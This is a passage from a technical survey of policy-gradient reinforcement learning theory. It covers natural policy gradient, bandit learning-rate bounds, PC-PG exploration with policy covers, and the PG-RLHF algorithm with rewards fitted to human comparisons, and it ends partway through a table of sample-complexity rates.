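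The delay compounds from one state to the next. At the far end of the chain, the algorithm needs at least about |S|/η steps, where |S| is the number of states and η is the step size. This is because the final states come in many copies, and each copy gets only a small share of the visits. From there, the time for state s is at least about the 1.5 power of the time for state s − 2. If the first time were 1,000 steps, ten such increases would bring it to about 10¹⁷³ steps, ignoring constants.

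The exact theorem covers discounts above 0.96 and step sizes below (1 − γ)²/5. For some constants c₁, c₂ and c₃, and any number of states |S| of at least c₃/(1 − γ)⁶, there is an MDP in which the algorithm needs at least

(c₁/η) · |S|^E steps, with E = 2^(c₂/(1 − γ)),

to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07. The best achievable values in the main states are close to 1, so this is a modest target.

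This is an extreme worst case. The proof keeps the chain shorter than 0.19/(1 − γ), so ten increases require a discount above 0.99. The one-step form of language-model training has no chain of states. The construction is more relevant to long responses where each token counts as an action. A model might often get some reward by guessing early, while a long derivation is rewarded only once the model can complete the later steps. Gradient ascent could then make the derivation less likely before the model learns to complete it.

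One remedy is to keep action probabilities from becoming tiny. Agarwal and colleagues add a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. They prove that softmax gradient ascent with this penalty converges at a polynomial rate, though the rate still contains D².

The usual KL penalty in RLHF is weaker in this respect. With a uniform reference policy over A actions, it never exceeds log A, even when the policy gives an action zero probability. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the closely related entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across actions, is enough for a polynomial convergence rate.

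### Natural policy gradient

Another remedy is to change the update. The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that describes how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. For a softmax policy with separate scores, the result is simple:

new π(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(η A^π(s, a)/(1 − γ)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The matrix cancels both factors that make the ordinary gradient small, namely how often the policy visits the state and how often it takes the action. A rare action with a large advantage therefore gains as quickly, in proportion to its probability, as a common one.

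The difference is large in the examples so far. The table compares how many steps it takes for the success probability to exceed one half, using exact gradients and a step size of 1.

| Problem | Ordinary softmax gradient | NPG |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, the good one at 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| Two responses, the good one at 0.001 | More than 500 | 7 |
| Chain of 20 choices, uniform start | About 76 billion | About 33 |

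Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient (NPG) comes within ε of the best policy's value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps, if the step size η is at least (1 − γ)² log A, where A is the number of actions. For a discount factor γ of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,000 steps, regardless of the number of states or the mismatch coefficient.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma again. Under the NPG update, each advantage is proportional to log(Z · new π / old π), so the lemma expresses the current gap as the decrease in KL divergence from the best policy to the current one, plus a term in log Z. Over all steps, the divergence can decrease by no more than its initial value, which is at most log A for a uniform start. The log Z terms are at most 1/(1 − γ) times the improvements in value, whose total is also bounded. The sum of the gaps over T steps is therefore bounded,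 and since the value never falls, the last gap is at most about that sum divided by T.

In the one-step form, stopping NPG early is equivalent to using a KL penalty, at least when every response has its own parameter. The rewards stay fixed, so T steps of size η multiply each response's original probability by exp(ηT · r(x, y)) and then normalise. The resulting policy is the exact solution of the penalised problem from the first section, with β = 1/(ηT) and the initial policy as the reference.

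Li and colleagues describe PPO as an NPG-based algorithm and see the contrast in rates as a reason for its practical success. However, when PPO starts on a new batch, all its probability ratios equal 1, so its first gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The NPG theorem therefore does not automatically apply to PPO.

### Why NPG still needs a broad start

The theorem assumes exact advantages in every state, including states that the policy almost never visits. On the chain, NPG improves the last choice first because it is given the exact advantage there from the start. An algorithm that estimates advantages from its own episodes would have no data on the last choice.

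Agarwal and colleagues therefore also analyse a version of NPG that estimates Q-values from samples. It fits a linear function of known features to the Q-values on the states and actions it visits, and uses the fitted values in place of the true advantages. Episodes start from a chosen distribution ν over states and actions. After T updates, the expected gap between the comparison policy and the best policy found is at most

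(BW/(1 − γ)) · √(2 log A / T) + √(4Aκ·ε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √(4A·ε_bias)/(1 − γ),

where B and W limit the size of the features and the fitted weights.

The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more updates. In the second term, ε_stat is the error from fitting the Q-values on a limited number of samples. The factor κ increases this error if the comparison policy depends on feature directions that ν rarely covers. In the third term, ε_bias is the transfer error, which is how far the best possible fit on the training distribution is from the true Q-values in the states the comparison policy visits. More data from the training distribution does not remove it.

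The transfer error is zero with separate parameters for every state and action, or in a linear MDP. A suitable ν can also keep κ roughly proportional to the number of features, regardless of the number of states. Under those conditions, the number of samples needed is polynomial. But ν has to spread across the feature space, and the theorem assumes that the algorithm can start its episodes from such a distribution. Later algorithms build a substitute, called a policy cover, from the policies they have already found.

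The bound also contains the number of actions A. If each whole response is an action, A is astronomically large. If each token is an action and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, A is much smaller, but the value-fitting error must still be 100,000 times smaller than with A = 1 to keep the second term the same size.

### When responses share parameters

A language model cannot have a separate score for every response, so training it on one response also changes the probabilities of others. This creates an obstacle that was absent from the earlier examples.

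*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies plain policy gradient in single-step bandits, using a policy that scores each action with a linear function of known features. Earlier analyses of such policies mostly focused on how closely a linear function could match the rewards. Lin and colleagues show that this does not determine whether softmax gradient ascent succeeds.

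In one of their examples, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and features of (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). No linear function of the features fits these rewards closely; the smallest possible error is about 14.2. With a suitable step size, exact gradient ascent still reaches the best action from every starting point. Swapping the features of the second and third actions raises the smallest error only slightly, to 14.3, but from some starting points the algorithm never reaches the best action.

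The order of the rewards explains the difference. Before the swap, the weights (−1, −1) give the actions scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which follow the order of their rewards. After the swap, no weights produce scores in that order. Gradient ascent can then get stuck on the action with reward 8, because every path to the action with reward 9 first passes through lower rewards.

Gradient ascent can fail even when a linear function of the features fits the rewards exactly. In another example, the rewards are 12, 8 and 4, and the features are (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). The weights (1.5, 1) reproduce the rewards, yet gradient ascent fails from some starting points. Moving the parameters along (0, 4), the difference between the second and third actions' features, favours the second action over the third but also lowers the score of the first action, which is the best, relative to the third's.

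In a bandit with exactly linear rewards, the value-based algorithm of Jin and colleagues finds a good policy, but a softmax policy gradient can fail to.

Lin and colleagues prove convergence when rewards are distinct and two main conditions hold. First, some linear function of the features must rank the actions correctly. Second, for any pair of actions, moving the parameters in the direction of the better action's features minus the worse action's must never lower the best action's score relative to any action worse than the better of the pair. With noisy rewards and a small enough learning rate, the expected shortfall then falls in proportion to 1/T. With any constant learning rate, the policy still converges, and the average shortfall eventually falls roughly as log(T)/T.

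The second condition corrects *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), which had concluded that a suitable order-preserving linear function was enough for softmax policy gradient to converge. Lin and colleagues present a counterexample. The earlier paper also shows that NPG converges if and only if the closest linear fit to the rewards still gives the best action the highest value. The two algorithms can therefore fail on different problems. None of these theorems covers neural networks, whose features change during training.

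### How small the learning rate has to be

Recent work on bandits with noisy rewards and a separate score for each arm, or action, has focused on the learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved steady expected progress with a constant learning rate of Δ²/(40K^1.5R³), where K is the number of arms, Δ is the smallest gap between rewards and R limits the size of the rewards. With ten arms, a gap of 0.1 and R = 1, that is about 0.000008. *Small steps no more* (2025) then proved that any constant learning rate leads to the best arm with probability one. But convergence may take very long, and a bound on regret has to account for the rounds before it.

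Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves such a bound. If the learning rate η is at most

Δ_min² / (120 · Δ_max · log(nK)),

then the expected regret over n rounds is of order K · log K · log n / η. Here Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best arm and a worse one. The proof shows that, with high probability, no worse arm ever gets far ahead of the best one. Regret then remains small because the best arm's score keeps rising.

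The permitted learning rate is still very small, at about 0.000005 for ten arms, gaps between 0.1 and 1, and a million rounds. Even if the hidden constant in the regret bound were 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible regret until about 100 million rounds.

Part of this caution is unavoidable. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the algorithm on a problem with one best arm, a second arm that is worse by a small Δ, and many arms that are worse by 1. If the learning rate is above a constant times Δ², regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

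Early in training, both good arms gain probability mainly because they beat the bad ones. The difference between the two is too small to have much effect, so noise determines which gains faster. By the time the bad arms have almost no probability left, one of the good arms has nearly all of it. If that arm is the second-best, the algorithm rarely samples the best arm and takes a very long time to correct the mistake. With only two arms this doesn't happen, and a learning rate just below Δ is enough.

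The newest result relaxes the limit on the learning rate. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that regret grows only logarithmically with time for learning rates up to about Δ_min/(2K), when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limit does not shrink as the number of rounds grows, but the regret bound includes a constant that is exponential in the number of arms. In the ten-arm example, the constant is about 7 × 10¹⁴ at the largest learning rate allowed.

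The exponential constant in Jia and Ouyang's bound makes it consistent with Lattimore's example. His example needs at least on the order of log(n/Δ) arms, so for a given number of arms it applies only up to an exponentially large number of rounds. Over that period, the bound is too large to rule out linear regret.

Language-model training could plausibly also select between two nearly equal responses by chance, since many responses are almost equally good. The bandit bounds are of little use for language models because both grow at least in proportion to the number of arms, which here is the number of possible responses. Lattimore's bound also assumes a uniform initial policy, though Jia and Ouyang's allows any initial policy.

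## PC-PG: adding exploration when the reward is known

The sampled version of NPG in the previous section needs a broad starting distribution, which an agent that always starts in the same state doesn't have. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) showed how a policy-gradient method can build one. Their algorithm, Policy Cover–Policy Gradient, keeps every policy it has trained and uses them to reach the states from which it trains the next one. The agent observes the true reward of each action it takes, so the algorithm uses no human comparisons or reward model.

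### The algorithm

PC-PG starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Run the newest policy from the start state and average φφᵀ over the state–action pairs it visits, where φ is the feature vector of a pair. This average is the policy's feature covariance.
2. Add up the covariances of all policies so far, plus a small multiple λ of the identity matrix, to get Σ. An equal mixture of these policies is the policy cover.
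3. Give a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) to every pair for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at least a threshold κ, and no bonus to the rest. (This κ has nothing to do with the κ in the NPG bound of the previous section.)
4. Train a new policy with NPG on the reward plus the bonus, starting from the cover.
5. Add the new policy to the cover.

The quantity φᵀΣ⁻¹φ also appears under the square root in Jin and colleagues' confidence width. Their bonus shrinks gradually as data accumulate, whereas PC-PG gives each state-action pair either the full bonus or none. With rewards between 0 and 1, the full bonus equals the highest possible return, so an unfamiliar pair always looks at least as good as any the agent already knows.

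To start from the cover, PC-PG picks one of the old policies at random, follows it from the real start state for a random number of steps, and then switches to the policy in training. This doesn't require placing the agent in an arbitrary state.

NPG changes the policy only in states where every action is familiar. In other states, the policy chooses at random among the actions that carry a bonus. The bonus complicates the value estimates because it jumps from zero to its full size and so isn't linear in the features. In a linear MDP, the Q-value minus the immediate bonus is exactly linear, so PC-PG fits a linear function to that difference and then adds the bonus back.

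### Two rounds on the chain

In the chain of 20 choices with four actions each, a uniform policy earns the reward about once in a trillion episodes. With one-hot features, Σ records how often the policies in the cover take each of the 80 state–action pairs. For simplicity, suppose a pair loses its bonus once the fractions of episodes in which each policy takes it sum to more than 0.05.

At first the cover contains only the uniform policy, which takes each action at position 1 in 25 per cent of episodes, each action at position 2 in about 6 per cent, and each action at position 3 in less than 2 per cent. The first two positions are therefore familiar, and everything from position 3 onwards carries the bonus. A random policy reaches position 3 from position 1 once in 16 attempts, and from position 2 once in 4, so NPG receives the bonus often enough to learn the first two choices. From position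 3 it acts at random.

In the second round, the cover includes this new policy, which reaches position 3 almost every time. The totals for each action therefore rise to about 0.27 at position 3 and 0.07 at position 4. Both positions lose their bonus, which now begins at position 5. NPG starts again from a uniform policy, but the cover supplies starting points at all four familiar positions, so NPG can learn the fourth choice first and work backwards.

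Each round adds two positions. After nine rounds, the newest policy makes the first 18 choices correctly and guesses the last two, so it earns the true reward once in 16 episodes on average. No bonus is left by then, so the tenth round trains on the reward alone.

The theorem's own settings remove the bonus much more slowly. With λ = 1, a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold κ is at most 0.000025 if the critic's weights can have norm 1 or more, so no pair can lose its bonus in fewer than about 40,000 rounds.

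### The guarantee for linear MDPs

In a linear MDP, with probability at least 1 − δ, PC-PG returns a policy whose value is at most ε below that of any comparison policy, including the best. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), log A, log(1/δ), the size of the MDP's parameters and the maximum information gain. This gain is the largest value of log det(I + Σᵢ Σ^πᵢ/λ) over all sequences of N policies, where Σ^πᵢ is the covariance of the i-th policy. With d features, it is at most about d log N. It can also stay small with infinitely many features, a case that the theorem of Jin and colleagues does not cover.

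The proof relies on each round's policy either being good or visiting unfamiliar pairs. Suppose the new policy spends a share p of its time on unfamiliar pairs, which are those with φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≥ κ. It then adds at least κp to a sum that the elliptical potential lemma limits to twice the information gain. Over all rounds, the shares therefore add up to at most twice the information gain divided by κ, however many states there are. With enough rounds, at least one policy collects almost no bonus, so its score on reward plus bonus is close to its true value. That score is also nearly as high as the comparison policy's true value, because the bonus is at least as large as what the comparison policy could earn on unfamiliar pairs.

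PC-PG's sample bound grows as 1/(ε¹¹(1 − γ)¹⁵). For a discount of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this factor alone is 10²⁶. The ε¹¹ arises because PC-PG runs about 1/ε³ rounds, with 1/ε² NPG updates per round and 1/ε⁶ samples per update. These numbers multiply because PC-PG collects fresh data for every update and discards it afterwards. In *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023) credit PC-PG as the first policy-optimisation algorithm to learn linear MDPs without assuming coverage, but think it highly unlikely that the problem needs so many samples.

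### When the features are wrong

The more general theorem drops the assumption that the MDP is linear. With a polynomial number of samples, PC-PG returns a policy whose value is at least

V* − ε − √(2A·ε_bias)/(1 − γ),

where V* is the value of the comparison policy and ε_bias is the transfer error. The detailed version in the appendix has a 4 in place of the 2, which matches the NPG bound in the previous section.

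The transfer error is the mean squared error of a linear function in the states the comparison policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly. The function is the one that best fits the Q-values, minus the bonus, on the states and actions the cover visits. The error must be small in every round and after every update. It is zero in a linear MDP, because the best fit is exact everywhere.

NPG's earlier bound also contained a factor for feature directions that the starting distribution rarely covers, and that factor could be infinite. PC-PG's bound doesn't have this factor because the bonus sends the agent in those directions. The bound still depends on the number of actions, A. With 4 actions, a discount of 0.9 and a transfer error of 0.0001, the bound on the loss is about 0.28 out of a maximum return of 10. If the actions were a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would be about 45, which is uninformative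 because it exceeds the maximum return.

Agarwal and colleagues think that methods that improve a policy in small steps tolerate wrong models better than methods based on Bellman backups. A Bellman backup computes the value of one state from the estimated values of the states that follow it, so it carries errors from states where the features are bad to states where they are good. PC-PG instead estimates Q-values from the returns of actual trajectories.

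The PC-PG paper's example is an MDP with two branches. Going left from the start earns 0.5, and going right leads into a binary tree of depth H, where the features may be arbitrarily misleading. The features on the left branch and for the first step to the right have nothing in common with those inside the tree. A linear MDP would need about 2^H dimensions to approximate this problem, or about a million for a depth of 20.

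PC-PG still finds a policy with value at least 0.5 − ε using polynomially many samples. The comparison policy that goes left never enters the tree, so errors there don't count towards the transfer error. A Bellman backup, however, would set the value of going right to the tree's value as estimated from the features. If that estimate is above 0.5 but the true value is below it, the agent wrongly goes right.

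Agarwal and colleagues explain why existing proofs fail, but they do not prove that every backup-based method must do badly. The separation between the two sets of features is also important, because without it errors made inside the tree could spoil PC-PG's estimates on the left branch too.

Their result on state aggregation gives a more direct comparison. Suppose an algorithm treats similar state–action pairs as if they were the same, and let the error of a group be the largest difference in rewards or transition probabilities between any two of its members. Standard guarantees for value-based and model-based algorithms lose about the worst group's error divided by (1 − γ)². PC-PG loses at most

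2 · E[ maxₐ error(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)³,

where the average runs over the states that the comparison policy visits.

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the grouping is perfect, except for an error of 0.5 in states where the comparison policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time. PC-PG's bound is then 1, while the standard bound is 50, which is useless because returns can't exceed 10. But if every group has an error of 0.001, the standard bound is 0.1 and PC-PG's is 2. PC-PG's guarantee is better when the errors are concentrated in states a good policy rarely visits, and worse when they are spread evenly. Part of the disadvantage comes from the large bonus, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a different construction would remove one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

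### Experiments

The implemented algorithm differs from the one in the theorems. It uses PPO with neural networks instead of NPG, takes φᵀΣ⁻¹φ itself as the bonus, and weights the policies in the cover to maximize their combined coverage. Agarwal and colleagues compared it with plain PPO and PPO plus random network distillation (RND), a common exploration bonus that is high where a network poorly predicts the output of a fixed random network.

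The hardest test was a pair of combination locks. The agent's first action selects a lock, and at every later step one action in ten is correct and the other nine lead to a dead end. Completing one lock gives a reward of 5, and completing the other gives 2. Each correct step gives a reward of −1/H, where H is the length of the lock, and a dead end gives 0, so the rewards along the way favour entering a dead end. The table gives the share of 20 runs that succeeded.

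| Length of lock | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO with RND | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| PC-PG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RND succeeds only about half the time because the agent explores one lock to the end, its policy quickly becomes deterministic, and it never goes back to try the other. PC-PG keeps its old policies, so it can still reach the lock it has not finished.

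In this test, PC-PG explored using only the bonus before training a policy on the reward, so the penalty for correct steps couldn't reduce its exploration. The features also directly encoded the lock, the position and the type of state, so Σ was close to a table of visit counts. The result is good evidence that a cover prevents forgetting, but weaker evidence that the method would work when nobody knows which features to count.

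The other two tests used five runs each. In 20 × 20 mazes with no reward, PPO had nothing to learn from, and the share of locations it visited stayed roughly constant over 10 million steps. RND explored somewhat further, and PC-PG quickly visited many more locations than either. In MountainCar, a control task in which a car receives a reward of 100 for reaching the top of a hill but loses reward for using its engine, PPO learned to do nothing. RND solved the task in only some runs, and PC-PG found a good policy in all five. The features used in MountainCar were ten random functions of the input, not hand-made for the task.

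### Optimistic policy optimisation

At about the same time, *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues) and *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues) also added exploration to policy gradients, by applying NPG's exponential update to optimistic values computed from all the data collected so far. Agarwal and colleagues regard both algorithms as effectively model-based, because the stored data amount to an estimate of the environment.

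Reusing data made the rates much better. For both algorithms, regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, which corresponds to about 1/ε² samples. Efroni and colleagues prove this for finite MDPs, so the gap in ε had closed by 2020 for small problems with observed rewards. Cai and colleagues prove it for linear mixture MDPs, in which d unknown numbers determine all the transitions. Extending the proof to linear MDPs, which have d unknown numbers for every state, took several more years.

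Sherman, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, explain what was in the way. As in the proof of Jin and colleagues, the error bound must hold for every value function the algorithm could produce, and therefore for every policy it could reach. The policy of Jin and colleagues depends only on the latest value estimate, but an NPG policy depends on the sum of all past estimates:

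π(a|s) ∝ exp(η · (Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a))).

The algorithms cap their linear estimates to keep them in a plausible range, so the sum of those estimates doesn't reduce to a single vector of d weights, as it would if every estimate were linear in the features. The number of possible policies then grows with every update, and the error bound grows with it.

Liu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by discarding old data, as PPO does. Their algorithm, Optimistic NPG, collects a batch with the current policy, computes optimistic Q-values from that batch, and makes an NPG update. Behaviour that the current policy no longer produces gets a large bonus again, which moves NPG back towards it, so the algorithm doesn't need to store a policy cover. It needs about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε² trajectories per batch, or 1/ε⁴ trajectories in total. Each update changes the policy so little that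 one batch can be reused for about H/ε updates, which reduces the total to 1/ε³. Liu and colleagues believe that the 1/ε⁴ result is the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method that has to explore.

Sherman and colleagues reached 1/ε² by removing the need for caps. Their algorithm begins with a warm-up phase, exploring without using the reward until nearly all reachable states are familiar. It then sets the estimated value of the remaining states to zero. In familiar states the regression errors are too small to push the estimates out of range, so the sum of past estimates stays simple.

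Cassel and Rosenberg (2024), in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization*, removed the warm-up, which they consider inefficient and hard to implement. They shrink a state–action pair's feature vector towards zero when there is little data on that pair, which keeps the estimates bounded without a cap. Whenever the determinant of the data matrix doubles, the algorithm recomputes the shrinkage and resets the policy to uniform.

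### Policy gradients against value-based rates

The table compares sample bounds for linear MDPs, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the horizon. It includes a 2021 algorithm by Zanette and colleagues, which improved greatly on PC-PG but was considerably more complicated.

| Algorithm | Samples to come within ε | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| PC-PG, 2020 | d³/ε¹¹ | 2,048 times |
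| Zanette and colleagues, 2021 | d³/ε³ | 8 times |
| Optimistic NPG, 2023 | d²/ε³ | 8 times |
| Sherman and colleagues, 2023 | d⁴/ε² | 4 times |
| Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024 | d³/ε² | 4 times |
| Value-based: Jin and colleagues, 2019 | d³/ε² | 4 times |
| Best value-based rate | d²/ε² | 4 times |

Cassel and Rosenberg's policy-optimisation algorithm has regret of order √(H⁴d³K) over K episodes. This matches the regret of Jin and colleagues' standard value-based algorithm, including in its dependence on the horizon, and the two need a similar amount of computation. Cassel and Rosenberg's algorithm still needs about Hd times as many samples as the known lower bound. Some value-based algorithms have reached the d²/ε² rate, but they either need an impractical amount of computation or have an extra term of order d⁴/ε or more. Cassel and Rosenberg say that improving their rate would take more sophisticated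 variance-reduction techniques, which nobody had yet applied to the usual KL-based form of policy optimisation.

The match also depends on the reward staying fixed. *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2023) studies the case where an adversary can change the reward between episodes and the agent sees only the rewards it collects. One of its algorithms achieves regret of order √K, but its efficient policy-optimisation algorithm achieves only order K^(3/4).

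Few interesting problems are exactly linear, and Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, extended the 1/ε² rate to general function classes. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value estimate, the critic. Their algorithm, NORA, needs about

dH⁵ log A/ε² + dH⁴ log|F|/ε²

trajectories, where |F| is the number of functions the critic can choose from and d now measures how complex the learning problem is. The number of actions enters only through its logarithm. That is about 12 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and about 1,150 if each action is a whole response of 100 such tokens.

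NORA gets this rate by relying heavily on ideas from value-based methods. Its critic estimates the Q-function of the best policy instead of the current one, because the current policy changes too quickly to be a stable target. The critic changes only about dH log T times in T episodes. After each change, NORA resets the actor to uniform and uses NPG updates to move it gradually towards the actions with the highest values under the new critic. A value-based algorithm would play those actions immediately.

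The critic also has to search for the highest value consistent with the data for every state and action, which is impractical with large neural networks. Tan and colleagues offer a version without optimism that uses existing offline data instead of this search. It needs at least about c·dH⁴/ε² offline samples, where c is smaller when those samples better cover what the best policy does.

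## PG-RLHF: policy gradient with exploration and a reward learned from comparisons

PC-PG requires the true reward of every action, which nobody can supply in RLHF. PG-RLHF, the main algorithm of Du and colleagues, keeps PC-PG's policy cover, exploration bonus and NPG updates, but replaces the true reward with one fitted to human comparisons of whole trajectories. It refits this reward in every round, so people judge new kinds of behaviour soon after the algorithm finds them.

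### One phase of the algorithm

Every episode begins in the same start state and ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The true reward of an action lies between 0 and 1 and equals φ(s, a)ᵀμ*, where φ is a known feature vector and μ* is an unknown vector of d weights. PG-RLHF works through N phases, and each phase has four steps:

1. Run the newest policy K times, record the features of the state–action pairs it visits, and add the policy to the cover.
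2. Ask people to compare M_HF pairs of trajectories. One trajectory in each pair comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy, starting from the cover on which the algorithm trained it. The other comes from a fixed baseline policy and begins at the normal start state.
3. Find the reward weights that make the answers most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, among all weight vectors of length at most 1.
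4. Train a new policy with T NPG updates on the fitted reward plus the exploration bonus, starting from the cover. Each update estimates Q-values from M_SGD fresh samples.

The bonus is the same as in PC-PG, and a state–action pair again counts as familiar when φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is below the threshold κ. The algorithm outputs a policy chosen at random from those of all N phases.

The fitted reward stays fixed throughout step 4, so the number of questions in a phase doesn't depend on how long the policy trains. But PG-RLHF asks M_HF new questions in each phase and fits the reward only to the new answers, even though the earlier answers concern the same reward function.

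### Which trajectories people have to compare

In the chain of 20 choices from the earlier sections, random behaviour almost never reaches the end. If people compared only random trajectories, their answers would contain no information about the reward for the last step, however many pairs they judged. Training a policy on the resulting reward model would not teach it to finish the chain.

In step 4, NPG estimates Q-values by starting at a state–action pair from the cover and following the current policy. Reward errors distort the update only when they occur along these trajectories. Du and colleagues therefore collect comparisons in the same way, starting at a state–action pair from a cover and following the policy that the algorithm trained on that cover.

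The match is never exact, because the comparisons come before the training. In phase n, people have judged the policies from phases 1 to n, but the algorithm is about to train policy n + 1, which may do something new. The fitted reward can be badly wrong about that new behaviour. The next phase's comparisons include the new policy, so the same mistake can't persist for long. The proof has to turn this argument into a bound on the total error over all phases.

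OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, which fitted the reward model before PPO began, had no such correction within a training run.

Starting from the cover also makes comparisons awkward for the labellers, because one trajectory in a pair may begin halfway through a task while the baseline trajectory begins at the start. In a conversation, for example, labellers would have to compare the second half of one exchange with the whole of another.

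### The guarantee, term by term

With high probability, the output policy falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of five terms, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A is the number of actions.

| Term | Cause | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √(A·ε_bias) / (1 − γ) | Transfer error ε_bias, from features that fit the Q-values badly where the best policy goes | Better features |
| 1 / ((1 − γ)³ √T) | Stopping NPG after T updates | More updates |
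| √(κN) / ((1 − γ)³ M_SGD^(1/4)) | Fitting Q-values on limited samples | More samples per update |
| √(κNd) / ((1 − γ)² √c_MLE · c_base^(1/4) · M_HF^(1/4)) | Fitting the reward to limited comparisons | More comparisons |
| d / (κN(1 − γ)) | Time that policies spend on unfamiliar pairs to collect the bonus | More phases |

The constant c_MLE measures how informative the comparisons are, and c_base describes the baseline policy. A linear MDP has no transfer error, so PG-RLHF can get arbitrarily close to the best policy. The shortfall from the best policy is measured in true reward, which the algorithm never observes.

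The product κN appears in three of the terms, and increasing it reduces one and increases the other two. More phases reduce the time spent collecting bonuses, because the elliptical potential lemma limits how often a policy can visit unfamiliar pairs. But the cover then contains more policies, and each gets a smaller share of the training data, so an error that is small on average over the cover can be large on pairs that only one policy visits. For a familiar pair, the squared error is at most about κN times the average over the cover, which gives the factor √(κN) in both estimation terms.

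Reducing the bonus term to ε requires κN to be about d/ε. As ε shrinks, this makes both estimation terms harder to control, in addition to the greater accuracy that a smaller ε requires.

### Keeping each trajectory whole

Every term except the reward-estimation error has a counterpart in the analysis of PC-PG. Bounding that error takes a new argument because the usual elliptical potential lemma assumes that each observation concerns a single state–action pair, while each observation in PG-RLHF is a single comparison between two sums of rewards.

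Let φ(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory τ. A comparison of τ₁ with τ₂ gives information about the weights only in the direction x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂). Let Σ_HF be the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity. The maximum-likelihood estimate μ̂ is close to the true weights μ* in directions where Σ_HF is large, but may be far from them in others.

The error in a Q-value is the expected error in total reward along a trajectory. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits it into two factors:

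E| φ(τ)ᵀ(μ̂ − μ*) | ≤ E‖φ(τ)‖ · ‖μ̂ − μ*‖.

The first norm uses Σ_HF⁻¹ and measures how unfamiliar the trajectory is. The second uses Σ_HF and measures how wrong the weights are. With enough comparisons, the second norm shrinks roughly as 1/√M_HF.

Keeping the sum inside the first norm matters because bounding each step's uncertainty separately and adding the bounds can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose every trajectory takes action a and then action b, each with its own feature, and the baseline takes neither. The comparisons then provide information about r(a) + r(b), but not about how the sum divides between the two actions. After 1,000 comparisons, with covariance I + Σxxᵀ, the squared norm of the trajectory's features is about 0.001. The squared norm for a or b alone is 0.50, and it never falls below one half, however many comparisons are added.

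If every trajectory of interest contains both actions, only the sum of their rewards matters, and the comparisons determine that sum well. NPG may also need b's reward alone when an episode starts from the cover just before b. In that case, the comparisons also include trajectories that start there, which separate the two rewards.

One mismatch remains. The matrix Σ_HF consists of differences between trajectories, while the norm involves the features of a single trajectory. Du and colleagues add and subtract the baseline's features:

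φ(τ) = [φ(τ) − φ(τ_base)] + φ(τ_base).

The part in brackets has the same form as the data. Each new policy contributes to the norm when the algorithm trains it and to the matrix one phase later, so the elliptical potential lemma applies with trajectories in place of state–action pairs. The lemma bounds the total squared norm over all phases by about d log N. The baseline's features contribute at most about (d/c_base)·log N if the comparisons vary enough in every direction that the baseline uses.

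With 110 features, a million phases and c_base = 0.5, the two bounds together average about 0.016 per phase. The reward model's predictions for a policy can therefore be far off in some phases, but not in most.

### Where the fourth root comes from

The weights converge at a rate of 1/√M_HF, but the rate in the theorem is M_HF^(−1/4). The slower rate comes from the step that turns errors in the Q-values into errors in the NPG update.

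NPG fits a linear function to the estimated Q-values by least squares. If the estimates are off by q on average, the squared loss of any candidate function changes by at most an amount proportional to q. Du and colleagues conclude that the mean squared difference between the functions fitted under the true and learned rewards is also at most proportional to q. The typical difference is therefore at most of order √q, which is M_HF^(−1/4) when q is of order 1/√M_HF.

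The bound in this step is looser than necessary. A least-squares fit is a projection onto a convex set, and projecting two targets onto the same convex set never moves them further apart. The root-mean-square difference between the fits is therefore at most the root-mean-square difference between the Q-values, with no further square root. With this tighter bound, the reward term would shrink as 1/√M_HF.

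### How comparisons and samples grow with accuracy

In the appendix, Du and colleagues set every parameter to bring the shortfall down to ε plus the transfer error. The table shows how those choices depend on ε, with γ, d, c_base and c_MLE held constant and logarithmic factors omitted.

| Quantity | Growth as ε shrinks |
|---|---|
| NPG updates per phase, T | 1/ε² |
| Phases, N | 1/ε⁶ |
| Samples per update, M_SGD | 1/ε⁶ |
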